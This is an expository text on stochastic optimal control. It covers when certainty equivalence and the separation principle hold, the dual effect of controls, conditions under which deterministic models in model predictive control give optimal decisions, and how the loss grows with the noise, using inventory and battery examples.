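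The control has a dual effect because it also sets the position of this boundary, which determines how much the controller learns from the measurement. With a = b = 1, the random part has variance 2. A boundary at zero splits its distribution in half and reduces the expected error variance to 0.73. With u(1) = 1, the measurement is less informative because it is more predictable, and the expected error variance is 0.94. With u(1) = 3, it is 1.79, so the controller learns little.

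For a normal distribution, the best single boundary is at the mean, which is zero. The most accurate estimate therefore comes from u(1) = 0, which is also the certainty-equivalent control. Both parts of the cost are smallest there, whatever the weights. At time 2 only one decision remains, so better information has no further use and the certainty-equivalent control is again optimal. Certainty equivalence therefore holds for all weights despite the dual effect.

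The agreement depends on the symmetric start. If the initial mean is 1 instead of 0 and all cost weights are 1, the certainty-equivalent control is −0.6, which leaves an expected state of 0.4. Certainty equivalence then fails by a very small margin, because the best control is about −0.62. The slightly larger control moves the expected state closer to zero, which makes the sign of x(2) more informative.

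A control can also affect the error variance without affecting the expected future cost. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) study a controller that observes y = θu + v, where u is the control, θ is an unknown constant and v is noise with variance 1. If the current estimate of θ has mean m and variance p, the next variance is p/(1 + pu²), so a control of larger magnitude always reduces the variance more.

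Let η be the reduction in variance that a control brings about. Before the measurement arrives, the next mean is itself random, with mean m and variance η. Suppose that the future cost is m² + λp for some constant λ. Its expected value after the measurement is

m² + η + λ(p − η) = m² + λp + (1 − λ)η.

When λ = 1, the future cost does not depend on the control. The certainty-equivalent control therefore minimises the total cost if it minimises the immediate cost, as Wang and colleagues assume it does. When λ > 1, information lowers the future cost, so the controller has a reason to experiment.

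They prove that, among sufficiently smooth future costs J(m, p), the neutral ones are exactly the solutions of the heat equation, ∂J/∂p = ½·∂²J/∂m². Under slightly stronger conditions, J is the future cost when θ is known, averaged over the possible values of θ. With λ = 1, for example, m² + p is the mean of θ². Learning θ earlier cannot lower that average. The result covers one step of dynamic programming with a given future cost. Proving certainty equivalence for a whole problem would require checking every step, and the true cost functions of this model generally have no closed form.

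### A weaker condition

The classical definition requires its condition to hold for every sequence of controls, including absurd ones. Derpich and Yüksel replace it with a condition on a chosen set of policies. The set must contain an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one, and all policies in it must give the same average error covariance E(Σ(k)) at each time. Unlike the classical condition, theirs does not require the covariance to agree for each record of measurements.

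They prove that certainty equivalence follows, for the same dynamics, costs and general measurements as in the 1974 theorem. This is because the estimation-error term in the cost formula is the same for an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. The remaining term is zero for the certainty-equivalent policy and cannot be negative for the optimal policy, so the certainty-equivalent policy costs no more.

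Their example is a sensor that is exact when the state lies between −M and M and noisy otherwise. A shop, for instance, might count the tins on its shelves exactly but miscount those it has to pile up in the yard. The initial state is uniform between −A and A, and each disturbance is uniform between −B and B. They choose the final cost so that the optimal feedback for a fully observed state has the same gain every week. This feedback leaves a fraction ρ of each deviation for the following week, so the state's absolute value never exceeds A + B/(1 − |ρ|), and they set M to this bound.

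With the long-run gain of 0.618 from the paint example, ρ is 0.382. If the stock starts within 5 tins of its target and weekly surprises are at most 2, M is about 8.2. Under the certainty-equivalent policy, the stock stays within that distance of its target and every count is exact, so the policy costs the same as the best policy for a visible state. No policy with the poorer sensor can cost less, so the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal. The classical condition fails because an order of 30 tins would push the stock into the yard and make the next count inexact, but no sensible policy would call for such an order.

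The hard part of applying the weaker condition is showing that the set contains an optimal policy. In the example, comparing the problem with one in which the state is visible showed this. Without a similar argument, the condition is hard to check, because the set containing only the certainty-equivalent policy satisfies it whenever certainty equivalence holds.

### Quantisers and event-triggered transmission

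Most dual effects are not so harmless. Any coarse quantiser can create one, because the control moves the state relative to the boundaries between cells. A shop that records only the number of full shelves learns more when its expected stock is near a level at which another shelf becomes full than when it is far from any such level.

Wireless sensors can also create a dual effect if, to save battery power or bandwidth, they transmit only when something noteworthy has happened. Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues (2011), in *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, analyse a linear system with Gaussian noise in which a scheduler next to the sensor observes the state and decides whether to send it. The controller either receives the exact state or can infer only that the state did not meet the criterion for sending. The controls help determine whether the state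 meets that criterion, so they affect the error covariance.

In the two-period example from Ramesh and colleagues, the scheduler sends the state whenever it is at least 0.5. The disturbances have variance 1 and all cost weights are 1. If the first message reports a state of 1, the certainty-equivalent control is −0.6, but the optimal control is about −0.57, because a slightly higher state is more likely to trigger the next message. The two rules agree in the second period, since no later decision could use another message. They also deduce the failure of certainty equivalence from the converse that Derpich and Yüksel later refuted, but the example establishes the failure without it.

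Removing past controls from the criterion for sending a message restores certainty equivalence. The decision to send may then depend only on the initial state and the disturbances. The scheduler can do this by comparing the state with a forecast based on the last message and the controls since then. The difference depends only on the disturbances, so no control can trigger or prevent a message. If the criterion is also symmetric, for example "send when the stock is more than two tins above or below the forecast", the absence of a message does not shift the estimate either, and the controller can keep using the forecast.

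A scheduler without a dual effect is convenient, but Ramesh and colleagues note that one with a dual effect may achieve a lower total cost. One also cannot remove the effect just by rewriting a given criterion in terms of the disturbances. Even if the rewritten criterion gives the same transmission times, the controller's choices no longer affect future messages, so it faces a different problem with different best controls.

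A third kind of sensor has noise that depends on the state, like a camera that captures nearby objects more sharply. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) identifies a dual effect in this case too. Active inference is a theory of behaviour that scores actions partly by the information they are expected to yield. According to the paper, this part of the score is constant when there is no second-order dual effect. A later section covers how a controller may use a dual effect deliberately.

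### Continuous time

In discrete time, the proof that orders do not affect the error worked one week at a time. The first order depends only on the first measurement, which no order has influenced. The shop can therefore subtract that order's effect from the second measurement, and do the same for each later week. This week-by-week argument is unavailable in continuous time, where the control at each instant depends on measurements up to that instant, and these depend on the control.

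Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, note that the early literature often passed over this circularity. If the control is a nonlinear function of the measurements, the state and the measurements are no longer Gaussian. One must then show that a nonlinear controller cannot extract more information from the data than a linear one. Some textbooks instead take the discrete-time covariance equation and let the time step shrink to zero, but this assumes what they need to prove. Even a small fixed delay between measurement and control would remove the problem, because the step-by-step argument would work again.

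The usual solution is to restrict the admissible policies. In 1968 Murray Wonham proved a separation theorem for controls that are a function of the current state estimate, with bounded steepness (a Lipschitz condition). His theorem covered costs more general than quadratic, but it required, among other things, as many measurements as state variables. In 1973 Anders Lindquist allowed every feedback law for which the closed-loop equations have a unique solution and the control depends only on what the measurements would have been without control.

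Georgiou and Lindquist replace these restrictions with one that engineers can interpret physically. They require that the feedback loop has a unique solution for every path of the noise, and that this solution at any time depends only on the noise up to then. They prove that the familiar combination of feedback gain and Kalman filter is the unique optimum among all control laws that meet this condition, linear or not. These include discontinuous laws, such as a relay with hysteresis.

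The "every path" condition excludes some control laws that are acceptable in probability theory. For example, take dx = u dt + dw with u = |x|^(2/3) near zero. With random noise, the solution is unique with probability one. But if the noise is exactly zero and the state starts at zero, the state can stay there for any length of time c and then leave along x = ((t − c)/3)³. The equations do not determine the system's behavior in this case, so Georgiou and Lindquist regard the law as physically questionable.

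Their approach also covers noise with jumps, as long as past data cannot predict its future changes. The conditional mean then replaces the Kalman estimate, and the resulting law is optimal provided that it satisfies the uniqueness requirement. This can be hard to check, and they could not do so for a simple example in which the state jumps up or down by 1 at a random time.

### Systems that switch between modes

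Some systems change their behaviour abruptly, as a solar power plant does when clouds arrive. Engineers often model them as linear systems whose coefficients depend on a mode that follows a Markov chain. If the controller observes the mode and has linear measurements of the state, separation still holds. The filter uses the coefficients of the current mode, and the error covariance depends on the modes so far but not on the controls.

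Guo and Wang (2025), in *A Separation Principle for Conditional Mean-Field Type Linear Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, extend this result to models of large populations that share the same switching environment. The dynamics and the cost depend on the individual state and control and on their averages given the history of modes. Ordinary dynamic programming does not apply because the cost contains the squares of these averages. Guo and Wang avoid the circularity of continuous time by splitting the state and the measurements into controlled and uncontrolled parts, and then derive the optimum by varying the control. The optimal control is again the feedback law for a fully observed state, applied to the estimate. The error covariance still does not depend on the control, but it now depends on which modes occur, so the controller can no longer compute it in advance.

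The problem is harder when the modes are hidden. Blom (2026), in *Separation principle for stochastic control of continuous-time Markov jump linear systems*, claims a general separation result for this case, using new coupled Riccati equations. The proof relies on the control not influencing the error covariance, and there are two reasons to doubt this step. First, with only one mode, the problem reduces to the ordinary one, but Blom's covariance equation then lacks both the noise and the correction from measurements, so it disagrees with the Kalman filter. Second, the control appears in Blom's own equation for the mode probabilities. If the mode decides whether a control pushes the state up or down, the controller can soon learn the direction by applying a large control, but learns nothing about it by applying zero control. The control therefore has a dual effect, and the proof does not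 show that certainty equivalence still holds.

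## A general test for whether a deterministic model is enough

The linear-quadratic proof used the quadratic value function only to show that the noise adds the same amount to the expected future cost whatever the shop orders. This suggests a test for other systems whose state the controller can see, which is to check whether the difference between the expected future cost and the future cost at the state a deterministic model predicts depends on the state or the control. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a theorem about model predictive control.

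### The condition and its proof

Let x⁺ be the random next state after control u in state x, and let g(x, u) be the cost of the period. The horizon is infinite, and a discount factor γ slightly below 1 keeps the total finite: a cost k periods ahead counts γ^k times. With V the value function, define

Q(x, u) = g(x, u) + γ·E V(x⁺),

the expected cost of applying u now and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal control in state x minimises Q.

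A model predictive controller approximates this problem in three steps. It cuts the horizon to N periods and adds a terminal cost for the rest. It plans fixed later controls, although the real ones will respond to what happens. And it replaces the random path of the state with a single path that follows a model, x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)). According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, this deterministic version is the most common one. Reinhardt and colleagues prove that its first control is nevertheless optimal if the terminal cost is V and, for some constant c,

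E V(x⁺) − V(f(x, u)) = c for all x and u.

The model f can be any function that satisfies the equation and whose predictions stay where V is finite. It need not be the mean.

For a plan of one period the proof takes one line. The controller minimises g(x, u) + γV(f(x, u)), which equals Q(x, u) − γc, so it picks the optimal control. For a longer plan, the condition lets us write the cost of each period as

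g(x(i), u(i)) = Q(x(i), u(i)) − γV(x(i+1)) − γc.

Now discount these costs and add them up. The V term from each period pairs with the Q term of the next, and the last one cancels the terminal cost. The plan therefore costs

Q(x(0), u(0)) + the sum over i = 1, …, N−1 of γ^i·[ Q(x(i), u(i)) − V(x(i)) ] − a constant.

Each bracket is the extra cost of choosing u(i) instead of the best control in state x(i). It is never negative, and the planner can make it zero. That leaves Q(x(0), u(0)) minus a constant, so the planner chooses the optimal first control whatever the horizon. The rest of the plan will not match what happens, but this does no harm because the controller plans again next period.

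If the gap E V(x⁺) − V(f(x, u)) depended on the state but not on the control, a one-period plan would still be optimal. A longer plan might not be, because the first control determines which states the model visits later, and the plan would not account for how the gap differs across those states.

### The mean model and the curvature of the value function

Engineers usually fit f to predict the mean of x⁺. The condition then asks whether the average of V equals V at the average, up to a constant. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of x⁺ and H the matrix of second derivatives of V at the mean. In a Taylor expansion of V around the mean, the linear term averages to zero, which leaves

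E V(x⁺) − V(f(x, u)) = ½·trace(ΣH) + R.

The remainder R contains the third and higher moments of the noise, multiplied by the corresponding derivatives of V. Reinhardt and colleagues bound R for value functions with at least three continuous derivatives.

In the linear-quadratic problem, V is x'Px plus a constant, so H = 2P and R = 0. The gap is trace(PΣ), the same noise cost as before. It is constant if Σ is constant, however large the noise. When the control changes the variance, the gap varies with the control. In the herd example with a squared cost, the gap was 0.16x² without treatment and 0.04x² with it.

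The gap between the expected cost and the deterministic model's cost also varies when the curvature does. Suppose the paint shop has one week left, an order of u tins costs u², and a final stock of s costs s² + s⁴/100. If the surprise in demand is +1 or −1 with equal odds, the gap is 1.01 + 0.06z², where z is the stock that the order would produce without noise. The deterministic model omits the term 0.06z², so the optimal policy brings the stock slightly closer to target. With two tins too many, the shop returns 1.01 tins under the deterministic model and 1.04 under the optimal policy. With ten too many, it returns 5.76 and 5.84.

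This is why mean models tend to work well for smooth problems in which the state settles near a fixed point. Reinhardt and colleagues consider the smallest bounded set that the state eventually enters and does not leave, under the optimal policy and small deviations from it. If the set is small, and the noise covariance and the curvature of V change smoothly, both are almost constant within it, and so is the gap. Tracking problems, where the cost penalises distance from a reference, are often of this kind. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason model predictive control handles complicated tracking tasks with mean models.

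Some problems without an explicit target behave in the same way. A factory that minimises its energy bill may do best by settling into steady operation at an efficient level. Control theorists call a deterministic problem dissipative if there is a function λ of the state for which

g(x, u) + λ(x) − λ(f(x, u))

is at least some increasing function of the distance from the best steady state. Along any path the added terms cancel, except at the two ends, so they do not change which path is best once the terminal cost accounts for them. The altered cost penalises distance from a target, and the problem is a tracking problem in disguise. For random systems there is a similar condition under which the distribution of the state converges, though it can converge to a wide distribution, and then the argument for a nearly constant gap no longer applies.

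The claim for smooth problems holds only locally and approximately, and Reinhardt and colleagues leave its full formal treatment to later work. The next section describes how the loss grows with the noise.

### A battery with two prices

Two examples from Reinhardt and colleagues show what happens outside this class. In both, x is the charge of a battery as a fraction of its capacity and

x⁺ = x + u + w,

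where u is the energy bought or sold and w is the imbalance between local production and consumption. The control must lie between −0.25 and 0.25, the charge must stay between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. The imbalance has mean zero, so the mean model is x + u. The deterministic controller allows for every possible imbalance when it keeps the charge within its limits. Only its cost calculation ignores the noise.

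In the first example, a unit of energy costs 2 to buy and earns 1 when sold. The imbalance is normal with standard deviation 0.05, limited to values between −0.05 and 0.05. The deterministic policy differs considerably from the optimal one, even though the value function looks almost linear, which suggests a gap close to zero. Reinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the charge, which varies over a large part of its range without settling and repeatedly reaches the lower limit.

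The policies differ in how they value stored energy. In the deterministic model, nothing ever drains the battery, so stored energy is useful only for sale, and discounting makes an early sale better than a late one. The controller therefore sells as fast as it can until the charge is 0.05, just enough to cover the worst imbalance. In the real system, it must then buy back energy at a price of 2 after every shortfall, having sold it at 1. The optimal policy keeps a stock of energy. In an approximate solution of the dynamic programming equation, it sells only when the battery is more than a quarter to a third full, depending on how the noise is limited, and buys only to restore the reserve of 0.05.

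By the same calculation, the gap is never more than a few thousandths, but it matters because the alternatives are so close in cost. Delaying a sale by one period costs the deterministic planner only one per cent of the price, and a slightly lower risk of having to buy is worth more than that. A small gap therefore does not guarantee a good decision. The quality of the decision depends on how much the gap changes between controls, relative to their other cost differences.

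### A kink where the system settles

In the second example, the cost is |x − ½| + |u|, and the imbalance has standard deviation 0.1 and lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The charge now settles in a region around ½. But the value function has a kink at ½, so it has no second derivative there, and the gap changes noticeably with the control.

The deterministic controller corrects every deviation completely, up to its limit of 0.25 per period. This makes sense in its model, where an uncorrected deviation incurs a cost equal to its size in every period, whereas correcting it incurs that cost only once. The optimal policy does nothing while the charge is within about 0.07 of one half (by a similar approximate calculation), and it corrects a larger deviation only to the edge of this band.

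The example of a shop with one week left shows why. Each tin of final deviation from target costs 1, each tin ordered or returned costs ½, and the surprise in demand is uniform between −2 and 2. If the shop aims to finish z tins above target, with z between −2 and 2, the expected final deviation is 1 + z²/4. Moving z from 1 to 0 saves only ¼ but costs ½, because demand may push the stock below the target anyway. A shop that starts five tins above target should therefore return four, at an expected cost of 3.25. In the deterministic model, each returned tin saves 1, so the shop returns all five, at an expected cost of 3.5.

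### A condition that is also necessary

If returns were free in this example, returning all five tins would be right, even though the gap still falls from 1 at z = 0 to 0 at z = 2. A constant gap is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024) give a necessary and sufficient condition in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*.

It uses the advantage A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x), the extra cost of choosing u now instead of the best control. (In machine learning, where one usually maximises a reward, the sign is reversed, hence the name.) The advantage is zero for every optimal control and positive for all others. Let Â be the same quantity computed entirely within the model. The model and the real problem have the same optimal controls in every state exactly when there are two strictly increasing functions α and β, both zero at zero, with

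α(A(x, u)) ≤ Â(x, u) ≤ β(A(x, u)) for all x and u.

With free returns, aiming for z instead of 0 adds a cost of z²/4 in reality and |z| in the model, as long as z lies between −2 and 2. For a one-tin error, the model's extra cost is four times the real one, but both are zero at z = 0 and increase as z moves away from it, so the condition holds. With a charge for returns, the real optimum moves to z = 1. The model's advantage there is ½ but the true advantage is zero, so no β satisfies the condition.

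For one direction of the proof, suppose a control is optimal in the model. Then Â is zero, so α(A) is zero and the control is truly optimal. The upper bound gives the converse in the same way. To show that the bounds must exist, the proof takes the smallest value of Â among all controls whose true cost exceeds the optimum by at least a given amount. This value must be positive, because otherwise a control that is truly suboptimal would be optimal in the model. The argument needs the smallest value to be attained, and the theorem assumes that the costs are bounded on a compact set.

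The model's value function may also be off by any function λ(x) of the state, because adding λ(x) shifts V̂ and Q̂ by the same amount and leaves the advantage unchanged. This covers a shop whose demand varies more in spring. The noise adds more to the shop's expected costs in spring, so the gap is not constant, but no order can change the season. The constant-gap condition is the special case in which α and β are identity functions and λ is constant.

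The necessary condition is hard to use as a check because verifying it requires knowing A, and anyone who knows A already knows the optimal controls. The condition is useful because it shows how wrong a model can be without affecting the decisions.

Both conditions concern models that predict one step ahead and are applied repeatedly to predict further. Some data-driven controllers instead predict the whole horizon at once from a list of planned controls. In *Data-Driven Predictive Control and MPC*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2024) found that the sufficient condition doesn't readily extend to these controllers, because one cannot always write them as a sequence of one-step decisions.

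### Models for deciding and models for predicting

Standard fitting methods estimate the mean of the next state or its most likely value, without taking the cost into account. In both battery examples, the mean model x + u has the smallest possible mean squared error but leads to the wrong decisions. More data would not help, since the model already predicts the mean exactly.

Other deterministic models do lead to the right actions. Let c be a constant and, for each x and u, let f(x, u) be a state at which V equals E V(x⁺) − c. For c = 0, such a state exists among the possible next states if V is continuous and those states form a connected set, because the expected value of V lies between its lowest and highest values on that set, and V takes every value in between. Anand and colleagues (2025) give this argument in favour of deterministic models, which are much easier to plan with than random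 ones.

However, the resulting model can be strange. Suppose a shop has V(z) = z² and surprises spread evenly around zero with variance s². For c = 0, the model must satisfy f² = z² + s². It can predict a stock slightly above s when z is slightly above zero and slightly below −s when z is slightly below zero, in which case it jumps at z = 0. For any c above s², f² would have to be negative near z = 0, so no model exists there. The ordinary model f = z is allowed only when c = s².

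Reinhardt and colleagues found the same three cases in the battery example with the kink, and Anand and colleagues report the constants. With c = 0.15 the model is undefined for some states and controls, and with c = 0.10 it is discontinuous. With c = 0.11 it is defined everywhere and continuous, but nonlinear, even though the mean of the real system is linear. Numerical optimisers generally rely on smooth models, so the planner may be unable to use a model that would yield optimal decisions.

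Even without noise, missing data can leave models that predict the same output but lead to different controls. Liu and Jansson (2026), in *The Prediction-to-Decision Gap*, consider a system whose next output is b times the control, with b unknown. If every recorded control and output is zero, any b fits the data. Starting from the estimate b = 0, the planner chooses zero controls, for which every model predicts zero output. But planning with each model separately to bring a later output to 1 gives a first control of b/(b² + ρ), where ρ is the weight on control effort. With ρ = 1, this is ½ for b = 1 and −½ for b = −1. In another of their examples, the models that fit the data predict different outputs but lead to the same first control.

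### Doing without the exact value function

The test is hard to use mainly because it contains V. Computing V is the hard part of the original problem, and a controller that had V could minimise g(x, u) + γ·E V(x⁺) directly, without a deterministic model. Researchers have therefore recently tried to get the benefit of the condition without checking it.

One approach is to adjust a fitted model according to the costs that the controller incurs. Anand and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a simulated house in Trondheim with four heat pumps, where the controller balances electricity prices against comfort. They fitted a linear mean model, then tuned its parameters by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve decisions from observed costs or rewards. After 90 simulated days of learning, performance over ten-day test periods was about 9 per cent better. The simulated house differed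 from the original model only by its noise, but the gain may not come entirely from handling noise better, because a tuned model can also compensate for the controller's short, 12-hour planning horizon and inexact terminal cost.

*Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) describes the same choice as a trade-off. Fixing the model at the current best estimate, as a certainty-equivalent controller does, leaves fewer parameters to tune and saves computation. Tuning the model too leaves more room to improve the controller.

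Another approach is to train the model by penalising errors in V at the predicted state, whereas ordinary fitting penalises errors in the state itself. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) study such methods in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. They prove that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic model gives V(f(x, u)) = E V(x⁺) exactly, though it may be hard to learn. They also note that a model of the mean does so only if V is linear plus a constant in the features that describe the state. A good decision does not require this exact match, since in the linear-quadratic problem the mean model underestimates every future cost by trace(PΣ) and still gives the optimal control.

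In experiments by Voelcker and colleagues, stochastic models did better on simulated dog tasks, while a deterministic model did best overall on simulated humanoid tasks. These results do not settle whether deterministic models suffice in practice. The dog simulator is deterministic, so the stochastic models' advantage there cannot come from noise in the system. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that stochastic models make it harder for the learned value function to exploit errors in the model.

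A third approach keeps the mean model and changes the function that the planner applies to its prediction. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) uses a post-decision value function, which gives the expected future cost after the control has acted but before the disturbance arrives. In the shop this is W(z) = E V(z + w), where z is the stock including the order. The controller then minimises g(x, u) + γW(x + u), which equals Q(x, u) whether or not the gap is constant. The controller can learn W from observed costs. Because W already includes the average over disturbances, the controller doesn't have to compute that average while planning.

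This works only if the post-decision state contains everything that helps predict the next disturbance. The learned function also describes the future costs of a particular policy, which may not be optimal. If the plan covers several periods, W accounts for the disturbances after the last planned control, but the earlier part of the plan still follows the deterministic model.

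## How much is lost when the conditions hold only roughly

Few real systems exactly meet the condition for zero loss, so it matters how fast the loss grows as a system departs from it. The loss grows slowly if the controller sees the state, the costs and dynamics are smooth, and there are no constraints. For such problems with a finite horizon, *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with noise of standard deviation s, the certainty-equivalent control differs from the optimal one by order s², and its expected cost exceeds the optimal cost by order s⁴. Halving small noise therefore cuts the extra cost to about a sixteenth.

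### Where the fourth power comes from

Return to the example in the previous section where the shop has one week left and ten tins too many, an order of u tins costs u², and a final stock of y tins costs y² + y⁴/100. Let the surprise in demand now be +s or −s with equal odds, and let z again be the stock that the order would produce without noise. The expected final cost is

z² + z⁴/100 + 0.06s²z² + s² + s⁴/100.

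As before, the only omitted term that can change the decision is 0.06s²z², which contains both the noise and the order. There is no term linear in s, because surprises average zero and their linear effects cancel. The best order therefore changes roughly in proportion to s² when s is small.

The deterministic order quantity is then close to the minimum of a smooth cost curve. The curve is flat there, so an error of d in the quantity adds about half the curvature times d² to the cost. Since d is of order s², the extra cost is of order s⁴. The deterministic model gives 5.76 tins whatever the noise, and the table compares this with the best decision.

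| Surprise s | Best return | Error of the deterministic return | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.78 | 0.021 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 5.84 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 6.08 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 6.84 | 1.07 | 4.3 |

Each time the noise doubles, the error grows by a factor of nearly four and the extra cost by a factor of nearly sixteen, except in the last row, where the factors are 3.4 and 13.5. Even in that row, the extra cost is only 5 per cent of the total.

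With several weeks to go, the value function depends on s, so Messerer and colleagues work backward from the horizon. The final cost does not depend on s, so it has no first-order term in s. If next week's value function has no first-order term, the same cancellation ensures that this week's has none either. This week's best control again changes only by order s². They expand the expected costs of the two policies in powers of s and show that the terms agree through s³. Skewed noise can add an s³ term, but the term is the same for both policies.

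The proof assumes that the costs and dynamics have derivatives of every order, and that the noise is bounded and independent over time. It also assumes that every decision has a single best control, with positive curvature around it. This last assumption fails when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side at equal cost but has less room on one side. Noise raises the expected costs of the two routes by different amounts of order s², so a deterministic planner that chooses the worse route incurs an extra cost of order s².

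### Feedback matters before the noise model does

The mathematician Wendell Fleming found the same rate in continuous time in 1971. As Parunandi and Chakravorty (2019), in *T-PFC*, restate his result, the optimal policy has an expected cost of

φ + s²θ + s⁴χ,

and the deterministic policy, applied to the same noisy system, has an expected cost of φ + s²θ + s⁴χ′. Here φ, θ, χ and χ′ are functions of the time and the state. Liptser, Runggaldier and Taksar, in *Deterministic approximation for stochastic control problems*, later allowed more general noise and rapid fluctuations in the dynamics. They proved that the deterministic control approaches optimality as the noise weakens and the fluctuations speed up.

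In *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020), Gul Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues derived the fourth-order rate for discrete time with short steps and identified which parts of a policy affect each term. The controls along the noise-free path determine φ. The s² term also depends on the linear part of the feedback, which is how strongly the control responds to small deviations from that path. The curvature of the feedback affects only higher powers of s.

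This explains why a fixed plan does so much worse than replanning with the same deterministic model. In the two-week paint problem, the fixed plan lost 0.5s² because it had no feedback. Replanning from the current state supplies the right feedback, so the only remaining loss is of order s⁴ and comes from ignoring future noise.

A controller can get most of this benefit without planning at every step. Parunandi and Chakravorty compute one noise-free path, add a linear correction for deviations, and plan again only if the system strays too far from the path. The correction has to allow for the curvature of the dynamics, so its gains differ from those of a standard linear-quadratic design. In their simulation of a car-like robot, the method performed about as well as full replanning over a wide range of noise levels and took roughly a hundredth of the computing time.

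Gul Mohamed and colleagues also compared replanning with a numerical solution of the full stochastic problem, on two nonlinear systems with a single state variable. Replanning did as well or better, even with noise. An exact solution would do at least as well as replanning on average, so the numerical solution, which used a grid of 200 states and estimated expectations from samples, must have contained errors. When the possible gain over replanning is only of order s⁴, small errors of this kind can outweigh it.

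Their controller always planned to the end of the task, as the controller of Messerer and colleagues does. When Gul Mohamed and colleagues had the simulated car plan only 5 steps ahead in a 30-step task, it did far worse. The fourth-order rate doesn't apply to the loss from a short horizon, which can be much larger than the loss from ignoring noise.

### An unstable system near a steep penalty

Messerer and colleagues tested their rates on a system with one state variable and the dynamics

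dx/dt = x + x³ + u.

The system is so unstable that, without control, a state that starts at 1 would grow to infinity within 0.35 time units. The controller acts in ten steps over two time units, and after each step a disturbance of +s or −s, with equal odds, moves the state. There are only 1,024 possible disturbance sequences, so Messerer and colleagues could compute both policies to numerical precision.

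The cost of each step is 5x² + u², plus a penalty of about 10 for each unit by which the state falls below −0.1, with the corner at −0.1 rounded off to keep the cost smooth. For small s, the differences in control and cost between the two policies grew as s² and s⁴ respectively, as predicted, and at s = 0.05 their expected costs were almost indistinguishable. Near s = 0.1, the differences no longer followed these rates for the larger starting states.

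Messerer and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty, which then begins to influence the solution. A disturbance of −0.1 is enough to move a state from zero to the edge of the penalty. The cost is smooth there, but it bends sharply over a width of only about 0.01. Its second derivative is about 510 in the bend, compared with 10 well away from it. A Taylor expansion around a point outside the bend therefore gives little information about the effect of a disturbance ten times as large as the bend's width.

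They conclude that a controller that accounts for uncertainty can do much better than a deterministic one only if there are large disturbances or constraints. This is a fair reading for smooth problems with a single best control at each step, but the theorem gives no value for the constant in front of s⁴, which depends on the horizon and on how sharply the costs and dynamics curve. The same noise level may therefore have little effect in one system and cause a significant loss in another.

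### Large and rare shocks

The theorem applies when the noise distribution keeps its shape and every possible disturbance shrinks by the same factor. The standard deviation can also be small because large disturbances are rare, and then the theorem's rate may be irrelevant.

Suppose that orders are free and the shop pays the square of its final deviation from target. If it ends more than eight tins short, it also loses a customer worth 10,000. Compare two kinds of surprise, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1:

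- The surprise is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The shop should aim for the target, as the deterministic model recommends, at an expected cost of 1.
- The surprise is zero with probability 0.99, and +10 or −10 with probability 0.005 each. Aiming for the target now has an expected cost of 51, while aiming two tins above it costs only 5.

If the rare surprises were a fifth smaller, the shop would never be more than eight tins short, and aiming for the target would again be optimal. The loss from certainty equivalence is therefore zero up to a standard deviation of 0.8, but 46 at 1. Someone who measured the loss at low noise and extrapolated with s⁴ would predict no loss at 1. The jump in cost violates the smoothness assumption, but a steep, smooth rise would have nearly the same effect.

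Normally distributed noise has no largest value, but a similar problem arises. *Optimal Control of Markov Diffusion Processes* (Fleming, 1978) considers a controller that tries to keep the state within a given region for a fixed time. Let q be the lowest probability any controller can achieve of the state leaving the region. As the noise scale s shrinks, −s²·log q approaches a constant c, so q behaves roughly like exp(−c/s²).

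Near s = 0, this function is smaller than any power of s, so all its Taylor coefficients there are zero. An expansion in powers of s therefore leaves out the effect of such exits, however large the loss they cause. With c = 0.05, the formula gives a probability of about two in a billion at s = 0.05 and about 0.7 per cent at s = 0.1. Doubling the noise thus multiplies the probability by more than three million, while s⁴ grows by a factor of 16.

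Corrections derived for small noise can also do harm when the noise is large. In *An approximation technique for small noise open loop control problems*, Holland (1978) calculated the best adjustment to a deterministic plan, fixed in advance, as the noise approaches zero. In his example, the adjustment reduced the expected cost by 4 per cent when the noise had a variance of 0.24 per unit of time. At a variance of 0.48, the adjusted plan was slightly worse than the original, and at a variance of 2 its expected cost was more than twice the original's.

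### A bound for imperfect measurements

None of these results covers imperfect measurements. A controller that has only an estimate of the state can also lose by choosing a control that suits the wrong state. Bozkurt and colleagues bound this loss for certainty equivalence in the second sense from the first section, where the controller applies to its estimate the policy that would be optimal for the same stochastic system if it could see the state. The bound holds for any estimate, including the latest raw measurement.

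The bound depends on the quality of the estimate and on three slopes. Let η(k) be the expected distance between the true state and the estimate in week k, for the least favourable record of measurements and controls that the controller might have. For a given control, let a change of one unit in the state change the week's cost by at most κ and shift the distribution of the next state by at most μ. (The shift is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.) Finally, let G(k) be the steepest slope of the value function of the visible system. For weeks 1 to T, the extra expected cost is at most

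2·[ the sum over k = 1, …, T of κη(k) + the sum over k = 1, …, T−1 of (μη(k) + η(k+1))·G(k+1) ].

The terms in the bracket are errors that arise from treating the estimate as the state. The predicted cost of week k can be wrong by κη(k). The prediction of next week's estimate can be wrong by μη(k) + η(k+1), where the first term comes from uncertainty about the current state and the second from the error in next week's estimate. Multiplying by G converts these errors into future costs. The factor of 2 arises because the controller may underestimate the cost of its own policy and overestimate the cost of the best one.

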